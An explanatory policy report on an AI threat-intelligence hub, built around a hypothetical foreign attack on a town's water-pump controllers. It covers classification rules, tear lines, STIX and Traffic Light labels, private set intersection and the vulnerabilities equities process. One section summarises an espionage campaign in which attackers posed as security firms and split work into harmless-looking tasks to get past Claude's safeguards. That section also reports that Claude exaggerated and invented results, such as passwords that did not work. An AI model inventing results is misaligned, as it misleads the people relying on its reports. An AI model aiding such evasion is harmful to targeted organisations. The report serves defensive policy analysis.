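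The classification order has a much faster route for emergencies. If there is an imminent threat to life, or if defending the homeland requires it, an agency head or a designated official may disclose classified information to people who would not otherwise qualify. They may disclose even reports that the originating agency has marked as needing its permission to share, though someone must promptly tell that agency afterwards. Officials should reveal as little as possible to as few people as possible, and the information remains classified.

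If the hackers were about to stop the town's pumps, an official could therefore call the utility employee and explain why the warning was serious. A hub should have someone with this authority on duty at night. But the rule would not have covered the earlier weeks, when the group was still looking for a flaw, unless officials interpreted "imminent" loosely.

Most warnings will need a tear line, which gives the substance of a classified report without identifying its sources or methods. The name comes from tearing off the bottom of the page and handing it over. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (ICD 209), a 2012 directive, sets the intelligence agencies' rules for tear lines. It tells writers to write for the "broadest possible readership", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2012). But it calls for a lower classification only "when possible", so the tear line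 of a Top Secret report may still be Secret, which would not help the town.

ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) goes a little further by asking for the lowest classification level that still protects the source. Neither rule saves much time if an author starts on the tear line days after finishing the full report. A hub could ask agencies to send the report and tear line together whenever an AI threat concerns a company or infrastructure operator.

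Officials can also set a date or event after which information is no longer classified. Hersman considers downgrading on a timetable essential for a hub. The default is far too slow, since information without an earlier date stays classified for ten years, and officials can extend that to 25. They could instead choose an event, such as the day the pump manufacturer releases a fix. Setting an early date or event works best if the hub keeps sources apart, because a combined report must stay classified as long as the source with the longest secrecy period.

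Finally, an intelligence agency can help companies without telling them any secrets. The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center does this kind of work, mainly to protect defense contractors. When the NSA announced its AI Security Center in 2023, director Paul Nakasone said the center would use foreign intelligence to help develop best practices and ways of evaluating AI security, according to Insurance Journal. Rosen and Covino want the NSA to extend its industry partnerships to frontier developers and the data centers that hold their models' weights, with voluntary help in detecting and analyzing threats.

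For example, the NSA could advise a developer to block a list of internet addresses, some of which the agency knew about only from intercepted messages. The developer would not need to know which ones. However, it would risk blocking innocent customers without seeing the evidence, and a mistake would be hard to challenge.

### The Critical Infrastructure Intelligence Initiative

Rosen and Covino suggest that ODNI model its channels to industry and to federal agencies' chief AI officers on an existing program, the Critical Infrastructure Intelligence Initiative. The program held monthly briefings by secure video for infrastructure operators with Secret clearances. They joined from state and local fusion centers, where different levels of government share threat information. According to ODNI's archived *Critical Infrastructure Intelligence Initiative* page, experts from the intelligence agencies,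 the Department of Homeland Security and CISA gave operators the classified background to recent public alerts so that they could decide which to act on first.

This is useful for a large power company that receives more alerts than it can handle. It would be much less useful in the water case, because the town's only IT employee has no clearance and a group that starts looking for a flaw just after one briefing could be exploiting it before the next. A hub could copy the secure video links and the mix of experts, but it would need to call urgent sessions at a few hours' notice and produce an unclassified version of each session.

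The program may no longer exist. ODNI's Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center ran it, and in 2025 the new intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, moved to fold that center's core functions into other offices. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on her plan called the center redundant because the National Intelligence Council already monitored cyber threats. The fact sheet estimated that this move would save $10 million a year.

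Current and former officials told Defense One (2025) that the center was critical for sharing cyber information within the government and with other governments. The Cipher Brief opinion article *Cutting Cyber Intelligence Undermines National Security* called the briefings a "lifeline" for operators and predicted that they would be scaled back or ended. It notes that Congress had never written the center into law, which gave lawmakers fewer ways to resist. An AI threat hub that exists only by executive decision could also disappear quickly.

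Neither side published evidence that the briefings had stopped an attack. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, found that pilot projects to share intelligence with particular industries had made progress in some industries but were not yet large or effective enough for the threat. It wanted intelligence officers and infrastructure operators to work together in a shared environment instead of just exchanging information.

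### One report in three versions

Suppose the NSA writes a Top Secret report on the group in the water case and places it in a compartment. The report says the agency has been reading the group's internal chat since September. It names the foreign intelligence service that pays the group, the officer in charge and the AI model the group uses. One member has written that a malformed message to the remote-access port of a common pump controller crashes versions 4.0 to 4.3. The officer wants a working attack by the end of the month. The NSA's analysts are highly confident about who the group is, but only moderately confident that the crash would let the group control a pump.

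A tear line at the Secret level might read: "A state-backed group is using a US commercial AI model to find flaws in a pump controller common at US water utilities. The group can probably crash versions 4.0 to 4.3 through remote access and may attack within weeks."

The town needs a warning it can use without a clearance: "Turn off remote access to the pump controller, versions 4.0 to 4.3, by 5 p.m. on Friday. Ask any outside contractor who maintains it to disconnect too. The manufacturer is investigating a possible flaw but has not confirmed it. If the controller restarts unexpectedly, switch to manual operation and call CISA."

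| Detail | Top Secret report | Secret tear line | Notice to utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Intercepted chat | Removed | Removed |
| Attacker | Named service and officer | "State-backed group" | Removed |
| AI model | Named | "US commercial AI model" | Removed |
| Product | Controller, versions 4.0 to 4.3 | Kept | Kept |
| Flaw | The message that causes the crash | "Crash … through remote access" | "Possible flaw" |
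| Timing | End of the month | "Within weeks" | A deadline for disconnecting |
| Confidence | High on the group, moderate on the flaw | "Probably" | "Not confirmed" |
| What to do | Nothing | Nothing | Disconnect, watch for restarts, call |

Removing the source takes away every reader's best reason to believe the warning. A cleared manager at a large utility may still take the tear line seriously because it mentions a foreign government. The employee in the town sees only an unconfirmed flaw and must decide whether it justifies sending someone to check pumps by hand all weekend. The NSA could make the notice firmer by letting CISA add that attackers were interested in the product, but the group would then be more likely to realize someone was listening.

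The town has little use for the group's name, but the developer needs to know which of its customers belong to the group, and the tear line does not even identify the developer's model. The manufacturer needs the message that causes the crash, but neither shorter version includes it. The hub would have to write separate versions for them instead of repeatedly trimming one text.

The instruction to disconnect has to come from someone at CISA, WaterISAC or the manufacturer, not from the secret report. Intelligence analysts know what the group is doing, but they may not know whether a utility can safely run the controller without remote access. The request to call outside contractors reflects a known problem in the industry. In *WaterISAC reckons with range of threats after summer of cyberattacks*, Starks (2026) reports that Tom Dobbins, who runs WaterISAC, named insecure connections through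 contractors among the industry's biggest weaknesses, along with control equipment exposed to the internet and poor basic security at smaller utilities.

The developer's report could solve part of the manufacturer's problem. If the eleven accounts asked about the same controller, the model's answers may describe the same crash. With the developer's permission, the hub could send the manufacturer those answers and leave out the intercepted chat. The NSA would still need to check that the timing did not reveal its source, but it would have far less to remove. A hub therefore has a practical reason to collect company reports even when the intelligence agencies already know about a threat.

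### Problems particular to AI companies

Earlier plans for sharing secrets with industry mostly concerned defense contractors and infrastructure operators, which are used to employing cleared staff. At a frontier developer, the best person to investigate the eleven accounts may be a Canadian who cannot get a US clearance. Hersman considers it unrealistic and inappropriate to share sensitive information widely inside these companies.

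She suggests that intelligence could help developers design classifiers, the filters that recognize dangerous requests. But if engineers trained a filter on the group's real prompts from a classified report, someone might be able to recover parts of those prompts by testing what the filter blocked. Officials would also have to decide whether the finished filter was itself classified. If it was, the developer could hardly run it on a public service. It would be safer for a cleared expert to describe the general pattern and for the company's engineers to invent their own examples, even if the filter then missed some of the group's requests.

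Testing a model against secret information is also difficult because the questions can be as sensitive as the answers. A question about an unusual step in making a nerve agent could reveal what the government knows about a foreign weapons program. Officials cannot type it into a chatbot that runs on its developer's ordinary servers, so they have to bring the model into a classified computing facility. CSET recommends that CAISI and the Energy Department's laboratories continue using classified datasets to evaluate models for chemical and biological risks.

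Testing a frontier model in a classified facility requires many specialized chips, and facilities with enough of them are expensive and slow to build. The developer must also trust the government with a copy of the model's weights, its most valuable secret. The engineers who know how to get the best performance from the model may lack clearances, so if it performs poorly, that could mean that it is harmless or that the testers set it up badly. After the test, the government may be able to give the company only a score or a general description of what went wrong. It should at least reveal which kind of safeguard failed, or the developer will not know what to fix.

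### The hub as a target

A hub would collect the information that attackers most want to steal. A list of unpatched flaws would show them how to break into other systems, and reports on suspicious users would show them which of their own accounts had drawn suspicion. Rival companies and foreign governments would also want developers' findings about unreleased models.

On November 24, 2026, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) disclosed that an intruder had gained access to a "limited subset" of its systems. Banks, casinos and other financial companies use a FinCEN website to report suspicious customers, and their reports go into a database that supports criminal, tax and national security investigations (Otto, 2026, *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*). An AI hub would work in much the same way, and Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for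 software flaws, also belongs to the Treasury.

FinCEN took some systems offline as a precaution. The filing website stayed up, though FinCEN warned that some services might be unavailable and gave affected companies more time to file. A telephone hotline kept working for urgent suspicions. A spokesperson said the FBI and CISA were helping to investigate and that there was no evidence that the main database of reports had been breached (Greig, 2026, *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*). By the next day, FinCEN had not disclosed how the intruder got in, how long the access lasted, or whether anyone had taken or altered data.

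The incident therefore does not prove that a central store of company reports will leak. But it came during a series of attacks on federal agencies, including the FBI, and on the same day as news of the breach at the CIA and ODNI. Greig relays reports that the hackers in the CIA case used Artex, a Chinese-made tool that lets any large language model automate several stages of a break-in. It is unclear whether the FinCEN and CIA incidents were connected.

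Banks must keep filing reports with FinCEN even if they doubt its security, but AI developers send most of their reports voluntarily, so one serious leak could end their cooperation with a hub.

A reporting website is hard to protect because it has to accept messages from outside. At a House hearing on December 1, the head of one banking regulator said his agency was taking a particularly critical look at its "public-facing portals" (Bracken, 2026, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*). A hub could move each report off its website within minutes, using equipment that lets data travel in only one direction. An intruder on the website would then find only the most recent reports.

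The hub could also keep everything on a classified network. The known intrusion at the CIA and ODNI involved an unclassified system, which is some reason to think this would help. But uncleared analysts at CISA could not search the reports, and officials would have to review anything before sending it back to a company.

### Central or distributed storage

In a central store, analysts can search all the reports at once. They might notice that five developers have received similar questions about the same pump controller from different accounts and addresses. A central store also lets the government concentrate its security staff on one system. But a single break-in could expose every company's reports.

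In a distributed system, each company keeps its own records and the hub asks for what it needs, so an intruder at the hub would find much less. But requests take longer, especially at night, and a company may have deleted its logs by the time the hub realizes they matter. Small companies may also protect their records less well than the hub would.

The water case shows how a hub could compare records without collecting them. The NSA has a list of internet addresses from intercepted messages, the developer has a list from its suspicious accounts, and neither wants to hand over its full list. Exchanging scrambled "fingerprints" of the addresses would not keep IPv4 addresses secret, because there are only about 4.3 billion of them and a computer could fingerprint them all and look up the matches.

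Private set intersection avoids this problem. In one version, both sides use the same public function to turn each address into a number, *h*. The developer raises its numbers to a secret power, *a*, and sends the results to the NSA. The NSA raises its own numbers to a different secret power, *b*, and sends those to the developer, which raises them to the power *a* and returns them in the same order. The NSA then raises the numbers the developer first sent to the power *b*. Because (*hᵃ*)*ᵇ* equals (*hᵇ*)*ᵃ*, any address on both lists produces the same final number. The calculation uses a kind of arithmetic that makes it infeasible to work out the secret powers from the numbers exchanged.

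The NSA learns which of its addresses the developer has seen. The developer learns only how many addresses the NSA submitted, which the agency can disguise by adding fake ones. If there is a match, the NSA could ask for the details of all eleven accounts so that the developer could not tell which one had matched. However, the method finds only exact matches, so it would miss a group that used new addresses for each account, and it would not replace analysts who can read the reports.

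A mixed system seems best for a hub. The central store would keep a short description of each report, the product or model involved, the date and a contact who can be reached at night. The company that found a flaw would keep the code that demonstrates it and send that code directly to the manufacturer. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already allows something similar in exceptional cases. Once the manufacturer has released a fix and utilities have had time to install it, the hub could delete most of what it holds about the flaw.

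An attacker could still learn from the descriptions alone where to look, so the hub would need a plan in case they were stolen. It should have a telephone line independent of its main systems, as FinCEN did, and it should not penalize companies for missing a deadline while it is offline. It should also warn, within a day, every company whose reports may have leaked, even if investigators do not yet know what the intruder took. A manufacturer that learned an attacker might know about an unpatched flaw in its product could then tell customers to disconnect the product before the fix was ready.

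## Combining the two streams into one assessment

In the water case, the hub's analyst would start with several pages of prose from the NSA about a hacking group and a spreadsheet from the developer listing eleven accounts with their internet addresses, opening dates and questions. The analyst would have to work out whether both describe the same people and, if so, how much more likely that makes an attack. One person could compare two reports by reading them, but a hub that receives hundreds a day needs software to find the pairs worth reading.

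### Common formats

Security teams often write threat reports in Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), a format that the standards body OASIS maintains. As OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) explains, STIX breaks a report into objects and the links between them. Some objects record observed facts, such as an internet address or a user account. Others describe what analysts infer from those facts, such as a threat actor or a campaign.

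The developer's report would contain eleven account objects, their addresses, and a software object for the pump program. The NSA's report would contain a threat actor object for the group. If the analyst concluded that the group controlled four of the accounts, they could add four links, each with its own confidence score, without altering either report.

A companion standard, TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information), carries STIX objects between computers. A hub could run a TAXII server, and WaterISAC's software could collect new warnings from it every few minutes. STIX files can also be sent in other ways, such as by email or on a disk. *CTI4AI* (2022), an early paper on sharing the weaknesses that testers find in AI models, used these existing channels as a starting point.

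### Handling marks

Companies that share threat reports usually label them with the Traffic Light Protocol. Its current version has five labels.

| Label | Who may receive the information | Possible use in the water case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the people the sender gave it to | The developer's suspicions about a named customer |
| Amber+strict | The recipient's organization | The eleven accounts' internet addresses |
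| Amber | The recipient's organization and clients who need it | Details of the flaw, sent to the pump manufacturer |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | A warning to WaterISAC's members |
| Clear | Anyone | A public notice to disconnect the controller |

Any company can put a traffic-light label on its own report, and readers need no clearance. The label has no legal force of its own, although someone who ignores it may lose the sender's trust or break a contract. These labels are easy to mistake for classification levels, but only government officials can classify information, and people can go to prison for mishandling classified information.

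A combined report needs both the classification marking and the developer's amber label. Without the amber label, an analyst might assume that anyone with a Top Secret clearance may see the customer list.

STIX can mark a whole object or a single field. In OASIS's example, an indicator's name is marked green, its description amber and its detection pattern red. OASIS sets no rule for conflicting marks. A hub would do better to remove the red field, send the rest and ask the sender whether it will relax the mark. Applying the strictest mark to everything would be simpler, but one red field could then keep the whole warning from the utilities.

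The STIX standard still uses the Traffic Light Protocol's older labels, which have "white" instead of "clear" and don't include "amber+strict". Software needs an add-on to support the current version, so a hub should check that its partners' systems recognize "amber+strict" before sending them anything with that label.

### One-way transfer

The analyst can compare the two reports only on a classified network, because the NSA's report cannot leave it. The developer's report can reach that network through a data diode, typically a fiber-optic link with only a transmitter at the unclassified end and only a receiver at the classified end, so secrets cannot leak out through it.

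A malicious file could still pass through the diode, so the hub has to inspect each report before sending it. STIX makes this easier because it is plain text with known fields, whereas a spreadsheet or PDF can hide working code. Because the diode carries data in only one direction, the classified side cannot confirm through it that a file arrived. The sending computer can send each file twice in case one copy is lost, and number the files so that staff on the classified side notice a gap and telephone for the missing report. The analyst's findings have to come back by a slower route, usually as a tear line that an official has reviewed.

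### What STIX cannot yet express about AI

STIX has no object for a prompt, a jailbreak or a capability finding. An analyst could record a jailbreak as an "attack pattern", the object for an attacker's methods, and describe it in prose. Another developer's staff could read the description, but their software could not extract the prompt, the model it worked on or how often it succeeded.

The software object has fields for a product's name, maker and version, but these are a poor guide to how an AI model will behave. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would look like two products, although they share an underlying model. The record for Fable 5 could look identical before and after Anthropic added the filter against Amazon's jailbreak. A useful record would list the underlying model, the safeguards in force and the date of the test.

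Capability findings fit STIX even less well. The analyst could put a test result in a general note, but there are no standard fields for what the testers asked, how much expert help they gave or whether the safeguards were on. Two developers' scores might look comparable even if only one had tested its model with every filter switched off.

Anyone can write an extension to fill such gaps. dogesec, a small company that makes threat-intelligence tools, has published a trial extension that adds an "ai-prompt" object. The extension keeps the text of the prompt separate from the analyst's view of what the user intended, so the analyst can change that view without altering the evidence. It also links prompts to ATLAS, a catalog of techniques for attacking AI systems.

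The trial indicator finds only exact copies of a prompt. In a later post, dogesec acknowledged that attackers can evade this kind of matching with small wording changes, and recommended NOVA, a set of detection rules designed for hostile prompts. The eleven accounts would be even harder to catch, because each question is harmless on its own and only the pattern across accounts is suspicious.

OASIS's draft *STIX Extension Definition Policy Version 1.0* (2025) says recipients may ignore extensions that do not interest them. It allows private extensions within a trusted group, and the OASIS committee can recommend a published extension or adopt it as a candidate for the standard. A hub could start with a private extension shared among the few frontier developers and publish it once it worked. The four jailbreak scores that Anthropic is drafting with other companies would fit naturally into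 such an extension.

### Matching accounts and actors

STIX helps with the simplest matches. By default, software calculates an internet address's identifier from the address itself, so the NSA and the developer would produce the same identifier for the same address without consulting each other.

A match may still mean little. Suppose the hackers use a commercial privacy service whose address also appears in the records of one in 10,000 of the developer's customers. If the developer has 50 million customers, about 5,000 will match, nearly all of them innocent. But if four of the eleven accounts match, coincidence is a poor explanation, because all eleven were already under suspicion for another reason. The analyst should still check whether the four share an ordinary connection, such as a university network.

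Matching groups is harder because each AI company, security firm and intelligence agency invents its own names for them. Anthropic labels the groups it finds with "GTG" and a number. Malpedia, an online catalog of malware and research about it, lists 37 such labels for Anthropic's September 2026 report alone. One organization may also count two groups where another counts one.

STIX has a "duplicate-of" link for recording that two objects describe the same thing, but an analyst has to decide whether they do. Linking the two records is safer than merging them. If the match is wrong, the analyst can withdraw the link, whereas a merged record may by then contain months of reports about both groups.

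### Counting one source twice

Even a correct match can mislead the analyst if both reports have the same original source. Suppose an FBI agent tells the developer that a foreign group is interested in pump controllers, without revealing that the NSA learned this from an intercepted chat. The developer includes the warning in its next report to the hub. The analyst now has a secret report and a company report that agree, but both come from the same chat.

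A calculation shows how much this matters. Before reading either report, the analyst thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the group is preparing an attack. This prior probability corresponds to odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49.

Each report's strength is its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of receiving such a report if the group is preparing an attack, divided by the chance of receiving it if the group is not. If the NSA would intercept this kind of chat from 30 percent of groups preparing attacks and 5 percent of those that were not, the ratio would be 30 ÷ 5, or 6. The company report has a ratio of 5. The analyst updates the odds by multiplying them by a report's ratio.

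| Step | Reports are independent | Company repeats the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before either report | 1 to 49 | 1 to 49 |
| After the secret report | 1 × 6 = 6 to 49 | 1 × 6 = 6 to 49 |
| After the company report | 6 × 5 = 30 to 49 | 6 × 1 = 6 to 49 |
| Probability | 30 ÷ (30 + 49) = about 38% | 6 ÷ (6 + 49) = about 11% |

The repeated tip has a ratio of 1 because the developer would have passed it on whether or not the group was preparing an attack. Two reports are "independent" here if, once we know whether the group is preparing an attack, receiving one does not change the probability of receiving the other.

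Many real cases fall between these two. The FBI's tip might lead the developer to search its logs and find the eleven accounts itself. The accounts are new evidence, but weaker than they look, because a search of millions of accounts for odd questions about pumps will find some. If the analyst lowers the ratio from 5 to 3, the odds become 18 to 49 and the probability about 27 percent.

If the hub's policy were to warn utilities at 25 percent, an analyst who counted a single intercepted chat twice would cause utilities to send people out to check pumps by hand. Dismissing independent evidence as a repeat would be just as serious a mistake, because the estimate would stay at 11 percent and the hub would send no warning.

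To avoid both mistakes, the hub needs to record who first observed each fact, when and how. CISA already asks in its checklist whether the sender saw the activity directly. The hub could also ask what prompted the sender to look, but a company may not know that an alert from its security supplier began as a government tip. The hub should therefore also keep its own log of which tips officials gave to whom. Much of that log would have to be classified.

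OASIS's rules do not guarantee that an object can be traced to its source. A sender who wants to remain anonymous can leave out the field that identifies an object's creator. Anyone who changes an object and passes it on must give it a new identifier, but OASIS only recommends adding a "derived-from" link to the original. The link is also easy to record backwards, because it runs from the original to the copy.

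A copy of a report that is not linked to the original can stay uncorrected when the company corrects the original. If the developer discovers that one account belongs to a student, its correction will keep the old identifier and automatically replace the old version, but not a copy that the hub reworded and gave a new identifier. A hub should require its own staff to include the link and should not count any report of unknown origin as confirmation of another.

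### Stating likelihood and confidence

US intelligence agencies follow a directive, ICD 203, when they write such estimates. Its text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), assigns probability ranges to seven expressions of likelihood. ODNI approved a further revision in June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards* page. STIX converts the same expressions to its own scale from 0 to 100, but with different boundaries.

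| Expression | ICD 203 | STIX |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | 0–9 |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 10–19 |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 20–39 |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 40–59 |
| Likely | 55–80% | 60–79 |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 80–89 |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 90–100 |

An estimate of 42 percent would be "unlikely" in an intelligence report but a "roughly even chance" if entered in the STIX confidence field. That field is also meant to record how sure the sender is that its data are correct, rather than how likely something is.

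ICD 203 distinguishes likelihood, the chance that something will happen, from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate are. Analysts may not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. In the water case, they could write: "The group is unlikely to be preparing an attack (about 38 percent). Our confidence is low because we have only one intercepted chat and one company's logs." They should also describe the quality of those sources, separate facts from assumptions, consider other explanations and name any evidence that would change their minds.

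Readers have often misunderstood statements of confidence. In a paper written in about 2019 and released later, the National Intelligence University (2024) reported that most agencies used high, moderate and low confidence but disagreed about what earned each level. All of them put most weight on the quality of sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was or whether someone might be deceiving them. Most reports seemed to be rated "moderate".

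If experienced officials find this confusing, the manager of a small utility will too. The verbal scale also makes the double-counting error hard to notice, since 11 percent is "very unlikely" and 38 percent is "unlikely". Many people would ignore both, although a 38 percent chance of an attack on the water supply would justify substantial precautions. A hub should give utilities the number, a sentence on the evidence behind it and a recommended action.

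### Pooling reports without naming companies

A developer may be willing to tell the hub, but not its rivals, how many suspicious accounts it has found. The simplest solution is for the hub to remove company names and publish only totals. The companies then have to trust the hub with their individual figures.

They can avoid even this with a method called secure summation. Suppose three developers have found 11, 4 and 0 accounts that asked about the pump program. The first splits 11 into three random numbers that add up to it, 7, −3 and 7, then keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The second does the same with 4, splitting it into 9, 1 and −6, and the third splits 0 into −5, 2 and 3. Each developer adds up the three numbers it now holds, giving 11, 0 and 4, and sends only that sum to the hub. The hub adds the sums and gets the total, 15. Real systems choose the pieces from a very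 large range so that the pieces reveal nothing about the original figures.

From a total alone, an analyst can see that interest in a product is rising across the industry, but not whether the 15 accounts belong to 15 people or to fewer people who signed up with more than one company. The analyst also cannot compare the accounts with the NSA's intercepts, ask a follow-up question, give less weight to a company that often raises false alarms, or tell whether two of the companies were repeating the same tip.

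Summaries are better suited to studying trends. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how they coordinate AI's work, not in their technical skill, and it updated its filters. A hub could do the same kind of analysis across several companies, but the results would not help anyone decide what to do about four particular accounts this week.

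A hub could give each developer a code name and let only two or three staff see the key. Analysts would know that two reports came from the same company without knowing which, and the staff with the key could pass the analysts' questions to that company. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement already lets members use each other's reports to develop indicators and profile attackers, so its members have agreed to share more than totals with each other.

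### The November 2025 espionage case

A 2025 espionage campaign shows what a single company can and cannot see. In mid-September, Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it called GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

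The attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms and split the job into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated from the speed and number of requests that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. People mainly chose the targets and approved the important steps. Over ten days, the company mapped the campaign, banned the accounts it found, notified affected organizations where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities.

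Outside experts complained that they could not check Anthropic's report. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, noted that it contained no indicators of compromise and that the techniques were all off the shelf, according to CyberScoop. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* also complained about the missing indicators and said Anthropic gave no hint of the evidence behind its "high confidence" attribution.

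In the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Toby Murray explained that without details such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, other organizations could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. By contrast, he noted, an advisory on Chinese espionage from CISA and its foreign partners did include such details.

This criticism is fair. Anthropic acknowledged that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on common tools, and argued that the new element was how they automated them. But this made other clues, such as server addresses, more important to defenders. Anthropic may have given indicators to victims and the authorities privately. The 2015 sharing act had also lapsed for most of the period between the investigation and the report, though Anthropic did not cite this as a reason for leaving anything out.

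Government data could have filled several gaps. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. Intercepted messages might have shown who directed the hackers, whether they also used other companies' models and what they wanted from each target. Anthropic also found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer operations. Intelligence agencies would have been better able to follow those operations.

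Agencies could also have helped check what had happened. Claude often exaggerated its results to the attackers and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic's logs were therefore weak evidence that a break-in had succeeded. Network records from the target, which CISA or the FBI could have requested, would have been much stronger evidence.

Anthropic does not describe what the authorities told it, so some of this may have happened in private. SC Media listed government statements and third-party validation among the evidence that security experts usually look for after a major incident. A government statement would have added little if officials had only repeated what Anthropic told them. CNAS later cited the campaign as a reason to update the sharing act, but its account relies on Anthropic's disclosure and so does not independently confirm it.

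Anthropic has since shared more of its evidence. Its next major misuse report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes samples of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. A hub could go further by publishing a joint advisory that lists the attackers' server addresses and states which findings came from the company, which came from the government, and which both reached independently.

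## Deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret

In the water case, the NSA knows of a message that crashes a common pump controller. The town needs the manufacturer to fix that flaw before the hackers can use it. But the same controller might run pumps at a foreign naval base, where American spies or military hackers could exploit the flaw until the base installed the fix.

A "zero-day" is a flaw that the product's maker does not know about and so has had no days to fix. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) describes zero-days as a strategic resource in the competition between the United States and China. The NSA both spies and defends networks, so it has reasons to keep zero-days secret and reasons to get them fixed.

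### How the equities process works

The government decides these cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" are the interests that agencies have in a flaw, such as a spying operation that depends on it. Officials set up the process in 2010 but kept it secret until 2014. That year, Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. ODNI denied the report and revealed the process as evidence that the government leaned toward telling makers about flaws. But according to Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, President Obama's former cybersecurity adviser Michael Daniel said that from 2010 to 2013 only the NSA had reviewed the flaws it knew about, and not in the way the rules required.

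The White House published the current charter in November 2017, amid concern about secret hacking tools that the government had lost and others had used in large attacks (The Washington Times, 2017). An agency must submit any newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known, unless an exception applies.

| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The agency describes the flaw to the secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or keeping it | As soon as practicable |
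| Notice | The secretariat tells the other agencies | 1 business day |
| Response | Agencies with an interest in the flaw agree or object | 5 business days |
| Talks | If they disagree, their experts look for a compromise | 7 business days |
| Decision | If the talks fail, the board seeks consensus and otherwise takes a majority vote | Monthly meeting, or sooner |
| Disclosure | The submitting agency tells the maker | 7 business days |
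| Review | The board looks again at the flaws it has kept | Every year |

Even if nobody objects, the time limits add up to 13 business days. A dispute could take 20, plus the wait for a board meeting. The hackers in the water case want a working attack by the end of the month. If the government learns that criminals or foreign adversaries are exploiting a flaw it has kept, the board's members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it. This faster route might not help the town, because the hackers have not exploited the flaw yet.

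The board has representatives from ODNI, the CIA, the White House budget office and seven departments: Defense, Justice, State, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and the Treasury. The NSA takes part through Defense and the FBI through Justice. No company or member of the public has a seat. The Treasury runs Gold Eagle and Commerce includes CAISI, so two departments that receive companies' reports also help decide which flaws to keep secret.

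The charter lists four groups of criteria. The defensive criteria are how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do, and whether enough users would install a fix to outweigh the risk of alerting attackers. The operational criteria are how useful the flaw is to spies, soldiers or police, and whether they could get the same result another way. The board also considers how much it would harm the government's relations with industry and with other countries if people learned that the government had known about the flaw. Katie Moussouris, who advised the government on cyber incidents and once worked at Microsoft, told Zetter Zero Day that there is no reliable formula for judging such risks. Even a manufacturer may not know how many medical devices or bank machines contain its code.

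The board has options between disclosure and secrecy. It can warn selected organizations, limit how agencies use the flaw, or inform the maker indirectly. In the water case, it could tell utilities to disconnect the controller without describing the message that crashes it.

An agency that loses a vote can appeal through the National Security Council's committees, but the manufacturer cannot, because it does not know that anyone has discussed its product.

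The exceptions cover partner agreements and sensitive operations, and a classified annex gives the details. According to Zetter Zero Day, agencies need not submit flaws they bought under a nondisclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. The agencies report these flaws to the board's chair, and the other members learn only how many flaws each agency has left out.

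### The published figures

The government disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public in fiscal 2023, according to the only public count, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Agencies had submitted 29 of them for the first time, and the board had kept the other ten secret in earlier years before reconsidering them. The office could not report how many the makers had fixed, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

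The appendix does not give the number of flaws the board kept secret. Officials have claimed that they disclose more than 90 percent of the flaws they review. If that was true of the new submissions in 2023, the board kept about three of some 32. This estimate leaves out exempt flaws and those the government was still keeping from earlier years. Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016), published before AI models could find flaws, reported an academic's estimate that the NSA's whole stockpile was probably in the dozens, though most of his audience had guessed hundreds.

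Congress has written only the reporting duty into law. A president can change the rest of the process, provided the administration tells the intelligence committees. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, warned that the Trump administration could switch the default from disclosing flaws to keeping them secret.

### Flaws that companies submit

Suppose the developer works out from the eleven accounts' questions how to crash the controller, and reports the flaw to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. Executive Order 14409 directs Gold Eagle to check reports and coordinate fixes, so the clearinghouse's purpose is defensive. But the order does not mention the equities process, forbid agencies to use submitted flaws in their own operations, or require anyone to tell the controller's maker. It calls for limits on use and disclosure only where developers give the government access to unreleased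 models. The Treasury must consult the NSA on the clearinghouse, but the order does not specify which NSA staff may read the reports.

The charter exempts flaws that come from security researchers and are meant for rapid disclosure. This should stop the board from voting to keep the developer's report secret, but an agency that has read the report could still exploit the flaw before the manufacturer fixes it.

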